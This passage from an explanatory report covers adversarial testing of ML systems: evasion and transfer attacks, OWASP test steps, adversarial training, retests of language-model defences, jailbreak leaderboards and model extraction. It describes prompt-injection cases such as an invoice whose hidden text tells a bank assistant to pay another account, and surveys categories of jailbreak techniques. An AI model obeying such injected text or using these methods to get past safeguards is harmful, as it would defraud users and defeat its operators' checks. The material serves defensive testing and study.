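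How well a transfer attack works depends heavily on the surrogate, the network used to create the adversarial images. Mądry and colleagues tested a network they had trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly and 50.0% under a white-box PGD attack of seven steps. When the adversarial images came from a second network trained in the same way, the first network's accuracy was 64.2%. When they came from a network with ordinary training, it was 86.0%, so the attack had almost no effect. A transfer attack may therefore fail only because the tester chose a poor surrogate.

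### The AI Exchange's test

OWASP's procedure starts by checking whether an attack is feasible. Testers set the perturbation limit by asking how far an input could stray from normal before an anomaly detector or a human reviewer caught it. They also ask whether an attacker could produce the input. For instance, if a system takes its pictures directly from a low-resolution camera, an attacker can't control individual pixels precisely. Lighting, noise and timing also affect what an attacker can produce.

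A small L-infinity limit would be the wrong criterion for the fraud detector, because the thief needs €500 to arrive, whether or not the new payment resembles the old one. A tester who has the weights can see that any payment of up to €125 to a new payee from an unfamiliar device gets through, so the thief can send the €500 in four payments. The tester can also see that changing the device flag from 1 to 0 lowers the original transfer's score from 1.5 to −0.5, so the full amount passes in a single payment. The formula doesn't show whether a thief can make a laptop look like the customer's phone, so the team has to try it against the bank's real device check. OWASP calls this a separate feasibility test.

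Next comes the search. OWASP describes four kinds, and the attacker's profile determines which ones apply.

| Search | What the tester may use | When to run it | Who it imitates at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's weights and gradients, for example with PGD | When the attacker could have full access to the weights | The engineer with the weights file |
| Black-box | Only the target's outputs, for example with Square Attack | When there was no white-box search, or it found nothing that counts | An attacker posing as a shop |
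| Transfer | A surrogate, attacked as if it were the target | When the attacker could find or build a model for a similar task | A gang with its own collection of payment records |
| Heuristic | Knowledge of the subject and some guesswork | When the earlier searches found nothing that counts | A thief who tries splitting a payment |

The white-box search should include small changes spread over the whole input and, where feasible, changes confined to one part of it, such as a sticker on a road sign. OWASP would allow a looser limit, or none, on these localized changes. The search should also start from inputs that belong to no class. For example, a heuristic tester might check whether the model mistakes a red balloon on a pavement for a stop sign.

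The system fails if testers find a feasible input that would cause unacceptable harm before a real attacker would run out of time or patience. A wrong answer alone doesn't count as a failure. For example, the bank may accept that an attacker can trick the detector into approving a €2 payment it would otherwise block. Depending on the use, unacceptable harm may come from a single input or only from a series of them.

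OWASP illustrates the procedure with a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The model isn't public and theft is very unlikely, so the tester skips the white-box search. A black-box search finds some adversarial examples, but most are infeasible and the rest are harmless. The tester then considers a transfer attack. Nobody has published a model for the task, but a database of horse pictures with ages is available, and the risk analysis includes an attacker who is an experienced machine-learning expert and has several days for the attack. So the tester trains a surrogate on the database and attacks it with PGD. Several of the resulting pictures fool the surrogate, and some of those also fool the real model. One of them would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test.

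If the risk analysis had considered only amateurs with a few hours to spend, the model would have passed, so the attacker profile needs as much scrutiny as the attack software. Given this finding, a cap on queries would not help, so the owner would have to make the model itself harder to fool or add a check outside it.

### Training on adversarial examples

The best-established way to make a model harder to fool is adversarial training. During training, the developer attacks each example with the current version of the model, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered example correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as one problem inside another:

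choose the weights that minimise the average of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over every allowed δ ]

The inner problem is the evasion attack from the start of this section, and the outer one is ordinary training on its results.

How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method and cut their network's error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, with larger perturbation limits, networks trained this way learned to handle the narrow set of examples that the one-step method produces but had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD worked better, and the CIFAR-10 network they trained this way kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack with a limit of 8/255.

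Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training. It also took far more computation, because each update needed seven gradient calculations for the attack on top of the usual one for the weights. The protection mainly covers the kind of change used in training, so a model hardened against faint changes to every pixel may still misclassify an image with a large change in one corner.

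NIST lists two alternatives that give proofs instead of test results. Randomized smoothing takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input. It can guarantee that no change to the input below a certain L2 size would alter that answer, but it lowers accuracy and certifies only some inputs. Formal verification checks the network's arithmetic directly, but is too slow for large networks.

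### How weak tests misled the field

For several years, researchers published defences that seemed to work until better attacks broke them. These defences often seemed to work because they made the gradient useless to the attacker. Suppose the bank rounded every amount to the nearest €100 before scoring it. Adding a cent to a €500 payment would not change the score, so the slope for the amount would be zero. A gradient attack on the amount would stop at its first step, and the tester might report that the detector was now robust, even though a payment of €100 would still pass as before.

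In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for this problem in nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. They found it in seven and, keeping to the attack limits set in each defence's paper, broke six completely and one partly. For steps like rounding, they ran the defence as normal but calculated the gradient as if the step were a smooth function with nearly the same output. For defences that altered the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences without the problem, and it still had 47% accuracy after the attacks.

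They also listed five signs that a test has been too weak:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no perturbation limit fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the attack success rate.

Each sign means that the stronger attack has got stuck. The second sign appears in Andriushchenko and colleagues' results for a network adversarially trained on handwritten digits. At an L2 limit of 2.0, PGD with 100 restarts left the network with 59.8% accuracy, while Square Attack, which had no access to the weights, reduced it to 16.7%.

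Other researchers began to treat the five signs as a complete test, which Athalye and colleagues had not intended. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the signs and still appear strong because of bad gradients. An adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence, is more reliable. NIST cites a study in which Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get around 13 published defences. Testers of language models need adaptive attacks for the same reason.

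Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two testers may design very different ones. AutoAttack provides a standard minimum test. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a third gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack. It needs no tuning, which removes a common source of overly favorable results. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that when AutoAttack's creators tested it on more than 50 defended models, they found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

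A fixed set of attacks also misses some weaknesses. Talluri describes a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. He also describes diffusion purification, a defence that uses an image generator to clean each input before classification. It looked strong, but its robustness collapsed once researchers calculated its gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, acknowledges the risk that new defences will be overfitted to AutoAttack, and invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks.

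### What the leaderboard shows

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models for the same task. The table gives the most robust model in each category as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10, with 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images and perturbation limit | Most robust model, unaltered images | Same model under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
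|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10 this is a large improvement over the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, but even the best models misclassify about a quarter of the images after changes that most people would barely see. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may understate what current methods can do.

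Part of the gap between the second and last columns exists because the ordinary models have better designs. When Bunzel compared models of the same or a closely related design, the average drop in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points in the first category, 3.5 in the second, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

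Whether the robust model is worth its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. The thresholds below use the first row and assume that the ordinary model gets everything wrong under attack. This exaggerates only slightly, since *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. If every mistake does equal harm, the robust model is better only when attacks make up more than about 7% of inputs. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold drops to about 0.08%. The ordinary model would probably suit a photo-sorting app but might not suit a bank.

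The leaderboard also tests one kind of change at a time, but attackers can choose whichever kind works. When Talluri tested leading models against several kinds of change, their worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points below their average robustness.

### Stickers on real road signs

All of these figures come from attacks on a model by itself. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took published attacks and tested them on commercially available cars. Academic researchers had designed stickers that hid a traffic sign from one recognition model and had reported that the stickers also worked on other models, but hardly anyone had checked this on a commercial system.

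The team first reproduced three of these attacks on academic models. The attacks' success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% were close to or above the published figures, so faulty reproduction was unlikely to explain a later failure. The team then tested stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on four unnamed car models from leading brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks, which are developed on surrogate models and then applied to the target.

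Of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car, 28 showed no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. But some attacks fooled a particular function of a particular car every time, so a low average across cars doesn't show that any one car is safe. One of these attacks had a reported transfer success rate below 20% in its original paper.

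Much of the gap probably comes from a design feature that the academic tests left out. Once the cars in the study recognised a sign, they kept it in memory until they had passed it. Stickers meant to hide a sign therefore have to work every time the camera might recognise it. If there are ten such moments, each independent, and the stickers work 90% of the time at each, the sign stays hidden with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. Under the same assumptions, a fake sign that registers only 10% of the time at each moment has about a 65% chance of registering at least once. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks to account for this memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

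A test of the recognition model alone would have overstated the danger from hidden signs and understated the danger from fake ones.

### Do real attackers work this way?

Critics of this research object that real attackers rarely use tiny, carefully calculated changes, and most of the evidence supports them. NIST describes a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial, image-based phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, none of which appeared to come from an optimisation method such as PGD. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the image. The identity-verification company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, one man used wigs to get past its face recognition as part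 of a $2.5 million fraud.

The phishing study covered only pages that the detector was unsure about, a limitation that favours the critics. Goodfellow and colleagues found that optimised attacks can produce wrong answers with high confidence, and the study would have missed any page that the detector confidently passed as safe. It therefore can't show that optimised attacks are rare, although it does show that simple tricks are common.

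Small-norm tests are still useful for comparing defences, because everyone can apply the same limit. A model that fails under a small limit will also fail under any larger limit that includes it, but a model that passes may still misclassify a cropped image or a person wearing a wig. OWASP lets testers skip the heuristic search once another search has found a harmful input. One such input is enough to fail the system, but the owner could then repair a weakness that only an expert would exploit and miss one that any thief could find. Heuristic attacks take little effort, so testers should usually run them anyway.

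## Testing a language model with adversarial prompts

An attacker needs no gradients to make a chatbot misbehave. The model accepts ordinary language, so anyone who can write can try.

Suppose the bank adds a chat assistant built on a language model. Customers ask it about blocked payments and upload letters and invoices. It can look up accounts, set up payments and, after an identity check, release a blocked one.

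In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for forging a bank statement. In direct prompt injection, a user's message overrides the instructions of the company that runs the product. For example, a thief might persuade an assistant to skip an identity check. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a customer might upload a builder's invoice that contains an instruction to pay a different account, written in white text on the white page so that the customer doesn't see it.

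The invoice attack is possible because the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the invoice all reach the model as text. Training teaches the model to give some of that text more authority, but the model can still give authority to the wrong text. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". An ordinary payment form avoids this problem because it stores whatever the customer types in the name box as a name.

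Sources define jailbreaks and prompt injection differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "jailbreak" for attacks in which a user works against the model's designer, and "prompt injection" for those in which an outsider works against the user. OWASP includes jailbreak attempts in its prompt injection test. A test report should therefore state who wrote the hostile text and whose instructions it was meant to override.

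### How prompt attacks differ from evasion

All of these attacks fit the definition of evasion because they change only the model's input. Nasr and colleagues regard them as the same problem that researchers have studied in classifiers for a decade, but NIST and OWASP put evasion under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI. One possible reason is that a model that writes text and operates other software can fail in more ways than one that returns a score. In the index to NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list evasion only as an attack on integrity, but list prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse.

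A tester can tell when a fraud detector is wrong because a payment either is fraud or isn't. A chatbot's reply has no such label, so somebody has to judge whether it is harmful. There is also no natural limit on the perturbation, since a jailbreak can be any text of any length. Indirect injection comes closest to having such a limit, because the planted text has to escape notice.

Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people still attack language models more successfully than automated methods do. Gradient search in particular is unreliable on text, because a word can't change by a small amount. Against image classifiers, however, simple algorithms such as PGD work better than any person could.

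Many jailbreaks combine several known techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 such techniques for the nonprofit FAR.AI. Of these, 23 frame the request in a particular way, for instance as fiction or as a document with gaps to fill, and 21 add something to it, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Another 17 change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image, and the remaining six are follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million possible attacks, so any test can cover only a sample of them.

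### Documents planted in a retrieval store

If the assistant searches the bank's internal wiki before it answers, an attacker who can edit the wiki can plant a page there. OWASP calls this corpus poisoning, but it isn't poisoning under the definition that applies to the fraud detector, because no training takes place.

If the planted page contains instructions, the attack is indirect prompt injection. But the page may contain only a false fact, such as the attacker's telephone number listed as the fraud team's. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would miss this, and the assistant, working as intended, would give customers the attacker's number.

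The attack resembles poisoning in how long it lasts. The attacker acts once, and the page affects every customer whose question retrieves it. The damage is much easier to repair, though, because the bank can delete the page without retraining the model. OWASP has testers confirm that the page's entries in the search index and any stored copies are deleted too.

OWASP has testers who plant a document check first whether the search returns it, then whether the model acts on it. Otherwise a team could credit the model with resisting a document it never received. Some of the planted documents should be poor matches for the question, since search systems sometimes return unexpected passages. Testers should also query the index directly with different users' credentials. If it returns a document the user has no right to see, the system fails the test, even if the model does not use it.

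### OWASP's nine steps

OWASP's prompt injection test would go roughly like this for the bank's assistant:

1. Collect known attacks from public repositories or a testing tool, and check that they cover the main strategies. Set aside any whose success the bank would accept, in case its view changes.
2. Tailor them to the system. A generic attack might try to make the assistant swear, while a tailored one tries to make it release a payment.
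3. Pair each attack with a detector, meaning an automatic check for whether the attack worked.
4. Include the indirect route by placing attacks in invoices and wiki pages, which then pass through the same filters as real ones.
5. Vary the attacks with synonyms, encodings and changes of format.
6. Run everything several times on the production configuration, including the same tools and permissions.
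7. Judge how much harm each successful attack would do.
8. Conclude. The system fails if the harm is unacceptable, given how likely the attack is.
9. Rerun the test regularly, and at least before deployment, with up-to-date attacks and detectors.

Detectors are easy to get wrong. In one of OWASP's examples, the attack asks for somebody's phone number and the detector looks for any series of digits, so it would also flag a date or an invoice number and would miss a phone number spelled out in words. Checking the system's actions is usually more reliable than checking the wording of its reply. In another OWASP example, a support ticket contains hidden text telling the system to find the main database password and put it in the reply. The detector checks whether the system used its password tool and then sent data outside.

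Some harm, such as dangerous advice, has no obvious pattern, so a person or another model has to judge it. Attackers can exploit a model used as a judge. One automated attacker built by Nasr and colleagues raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. The team checked every attack it reported by hand.

In step 5, the testers are mostly attacking the filters around the model, which OWASP describes as essentially an evasion test. OWASP gives a system little credit for blocking some variations of an attack, because anyone can download a tool that produces more. It also tells testers to assume that attackers know every published attack, which makes the likelihood of a direct attack high. The likelihood of an indirect attack depends on whether the attacker can get text into the invoice or wiki unnoticed. The bank may accept the risk of an attack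 that succeeds but raises an alarm, if staff could respond in time to limit the damage.

An assistant that refused every request would pass all nine steps, so it also needs positive testing with harmless inputs, as the fraud detector does. A genuine invoice might include a request to ignore the previous invoice, and a crude filter could mistake that for an attack. The bank needs to know how often such mistakes happen before it turns the filter on.

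### Small success rates and many attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails nine times may work on the tenth. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, about 63% in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and more than 99% in 500. A tester who makes 100 tries against the same weakness would see no successes about 37% of the time.

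Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 1% of prompts always work and the other 99% never do. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of succeeding, while one who sends 100 different prompts has about a 63% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better still.

A success rate therefore needs to be reported with the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, includes that number in its measure. It counts the model as successful only if the model avoids unsafe assistance in all n jailbreak attempts.

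Grader errors add up in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) warns that results vary more at high budgets because the model must behave correctly and the grader must judge correctly every time. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, a model that never misbehaved would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 attempts.

### Twelve defences retested

Published defences for language models have repeated the history of defences for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues, who work at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 language model defences with adaptive attacks. In the original evaluations, attack success rates against most of them were near zero. Some reword the model's instructions, and others train the model on known attacks. Several put a separate filter before or after the model, and two rely on a check that the attacker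 isn't expected to know about.

The team's automated attacks all repeatedly propose prompts, score the results and use the most promising prompts to write better ones. In the search version, one language model writes the prompts and another scores the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. A reinforcement-learning version also updates the attacking model's weights, so the model gets better at attacking the particular defence being tested. The team also adapted a gradient attack for one defence and held a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

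Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The search raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, from a reported 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed every time.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an AI agent does office and travel tasks while some of the material it reads contains injected instructions.

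| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
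| MELON (repeats the run without the user's request and compares) | 0% | 89% | 58% |

A successful search typically took 13 to 46 queries. Relying on a fixed list of attacks would be even more misleading for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model. With no added defence, the fixed attack never worked on it, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

PIGuard blocked more attacks than any other defence in the table, but the last column shows that the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. A bank that tested only with attacks would probably have missed this and chosen PIGuard.

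On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it compares many people with a single automated run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most human attempts failed, and against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked.

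The study gave its attackers a lot of computing power and, when they attacked a filter, let them see its confidence score, which a real product might not reveal. The results therefore show that these defences can be broken, but they are a poor guide to how hard they would be for a criminal to break. The study also left out a more promising group of defences, in which the system plans its actions before reading anything untrusted. Injected text can't add a step to such a plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios. But these defences suit only some tasks, and a system with a fixed plan to "pay this invoice" could still send the money to whatever account number the invoice gives.

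### How much effort a current model takes to break

Experts now need hours to break the best-protected models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. According to the UK government, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute still found a way past every system it tested. In 2026, its red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

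An outsider might need longer than the institute, which sometimes has privileged access. For one test of safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, let it read the safety monitors' reasoning and switched off some protections at its request. But an attacker can also take weeks, and a universal jailbreak can be reused once found.

The effort also depends on what the attacker wants. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but much less time for other harmful subjects. He attributes improved resistance to jailbreaks to companies' investment in particular safeguards, such as separate filters, rather than to more capable models. A bank therefore can't assume that a model with strong protection against bioweapons requests will protect its customers' accounts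 equally well.

Timm and colleagues compared companies in July 2026 using 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random from their 67 techniques and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Among 500 by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
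|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the two models that withstood the attacks, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group's press release, puts the cost above $14,200. That figure applies only to this search method, which used fixed attacks and left out ones that adapt to the target because they cost too much to run at this scale. In February, UK AISI had already announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The results are good evidence that these two models resist common, cheap attacks, but little evidence of how they would fare against a determined attacker.

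The counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low, because the team's automated grader missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks when checked against human judgements on 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses. A strict grader suits a public ranking, where a false accusation is harmful. A bank testing its own assistant might prefer a grader that misses fewer jailbreaks, and have staff check the extra responses it flags.

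AI companies now automate much of this work themselves. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, it also improved the model's training, and OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of such a gap can come from the choice of prompts. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set contains prompts designed to beat earlier models, so those models were expected to do worse on it.

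Indirect injection remains harder to stop than direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports this pattern for GPT-5.6, and it also appears in Astra's results. Against OpenAI's automated attacker, Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, while the earlier model resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker has about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, and about an 88% chance in 1,000.

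OpenAI had also trained Astra against this type of automated attacker, so a test by the security company Gray Swan is a useful outside check. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from public contests held earlier in 2026. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but the contests took place months before Astra's release, so the attacks weren't designed for it.

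A newer version of a model can also be easier to jailbreak than the one before it. According to a review on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, OpenAI disclosed in its report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and that it had changed which high-risk requests they refuse. A bank should therefore repeat the whole test when its supplier replaces the model behind its assistant, even if the supplier describes the new model as an improvement.

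## Testing whether a model can be copied through queries

An attacker posing as a shop can query the bank's scoring service for months, paying every invoice, and use the scores to build a copy of the fraud detector. How good the copy has to be depends on what the attacker wants it for.

### Accuracy, fidelity and parameters

A rival who wants to sell fraud scores needs a copy that catches fraud, preferably without the bank's mistakes. A thief who wants to practise evasion needs a copy that repeats those mistakes, because they let fraudulent payments through. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls the rival's goal accuracy and the thief's goal fidelity. If the detector is right about 90 payments out of 100, a copy that is right about all 100 has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, while a copy that makes the same ten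 mistakes and no others has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity.

The most ambitious goal is to recover the model's parameters, which gives perfect fidelity on every input. With neural networks, even a perfect attack can't identify the exact parameters. These networks pass their inputs through layers of small units called neurons. For the most common type of neuron, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. An attacker can't tell the two versions apart through queries, but either one behaves exactly like the original.

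### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Take a logistic regression with two features, two weights and a constant, called the bias:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

The attacker knows the form of the equation but not the three numbers. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), turn a probability back into s, so every answer gives one linear equation. Three queries are enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the log-odds equal |
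|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | The bias |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.50 | The bias plus the first weight |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | The bias plus the second weight |

Subtracting the bias gives weights of 2 and −1. If the service rounds its answers to two decimals, the attacker sees 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and calculates weights of about 1.95 and −0.98. Even with one decimal, the attacker gets 1.79 and −0.81.

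Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that models on real services can be copied through queries. A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so copying it takes d + 1 queries, however much data the owner used to train it. Copying their test models took 41 queries on average. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's machine-learning service. One copy took 1,485 queries, some of which were used to work out how Amazon converted raw inputs into features. The attack took two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents, and the copy matched the original on every input they tried.

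Hiding the probabilities slows the attack. If the service returns only "blocked" or "allowed", the attacker can hold x₁ at 0 and search for the value of x₂ where the answer flips, halving the range with each query. The answer flips at x₂ = 0.5 when x₁ is 0, and at x₂ = 2.5 when x₁ is 1. Those two points fix the line between the two answers, x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5, which lets the attacker copy every decision. The attacker still can't recover the probabilities, because doubling both weights and the bias would give the same line. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, a search of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. A different method, which involved training a rough copy, querying the points where the copy's predictions were least certain, and training it again, reached more than 99% agreement with 827 queries.

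Explanations can reveal more than scores do. A counterfactual explanation gives a user the smallest change that would have altered the decision. For the query (0, 0), that change leads to the point (−0.2, 0.1), which lies on the line between the two answers. The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change gives the ratio of the weights, 2 to −1. The end point then gives the bias on the same scale, so one query reveals the whole decision rule. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a proof by Otto and colleagues that a single counterfactual is enough for any linear classifier, provided the service uses a smooth distance measure, such as straight-line distance. Explanations can also make neural networks easier to copy. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, describes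 a copy of a digit-reading network that reached 95% accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

### Training a surrogate on the answers

Solving equations becomes impractical for large models, so attackers usually train a surrogate on the target's answers. In Knockoff Nets, a well-known method, the attacker sends the target a collection of public images, records the probabilities it returns, and trains a publicly available network to reproduce them. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the attacker doesn't need to know the target's design, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attack takes thousands of queries. Methods that generate artificial inputs need millions, as *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes.

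Jagielski and colleagues cut the number of queries further with MixMatch, a training method that also uses images the attacker never sends to the target. The copy is trained on its own predicted labels for those images. The table shows fidelity on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photos.

| Queries | CIFAR-10, queried images only | CIFAR-10, MixMatch | SVHN, queried images only | SVHN, MixMatch |
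|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.6% | 88.8% | 79.5% | 96.4% |
| 1,000 | 74.0% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 97.5% |
| 4,000 | 87.4% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 97.6% |

The experiment made the attack easier because the attacker had all of the target's training images and lacked only the labels. Few shops trying to copy a bank's model would have the bank's payment records.

Surrogates rarely match the original completely, because training involves chance. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on the original's own training data, small pictures of clothes, with the same settings. The copies agreed with the original on about 93.4% of test images. Using the same random starting weights and the same order of examples raised this only to 93.7%, because arithmetic on graphics chips varies slightly between runs. The limit depends on the task, and the SVHN figures are higher. The clothing copies agreed with the original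 on only 67% of adversarial examples, so a copy can match the original closely on ordinary inputs but much less closely on the inputs used for evasion.

### Exact recovery of small neural networks

Parameter recovery avoids this problem, but so far it works only on small networks. Most of the research concerns neurons that output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Say a neuron with inputs a and b adds 3 × max(0, 2a − b) to a network's output. While 2a − b is negative, the neuron adds nothing. Once it is positive, raising a by 1 adds 6 to the output and raising b by 1 subtracts 3. An attacker who moves the input along a line will see the slope of the output change where the neuron switches on. The changes in slope for a and b, 6 and −3, have the same ratio as the neuron's weights, 2 and −1. The attacker finds such a point for every neuron, works out which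 side of it is the "on" side, and solves for the final layer with algebra.

Jagielski and colleagues used queries to copy neural networks with one hidden layer, which is a layer of neurons between the input and output layers. For a digit-recognition network with 12,500 parameters, they used about 150,000 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. For a network with 100,000 parameters, they needed about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on two images.

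Depth makes recovery much harder, because switching points from different layers look alike and small errors in one layer grow in the next. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, whereas earlier attacks had stalled at about the third layer. These networks had only eight neurons in each layer. They also assumed that the attacker knows the network's design, can send any numbers as input, and receives unrounded scores.

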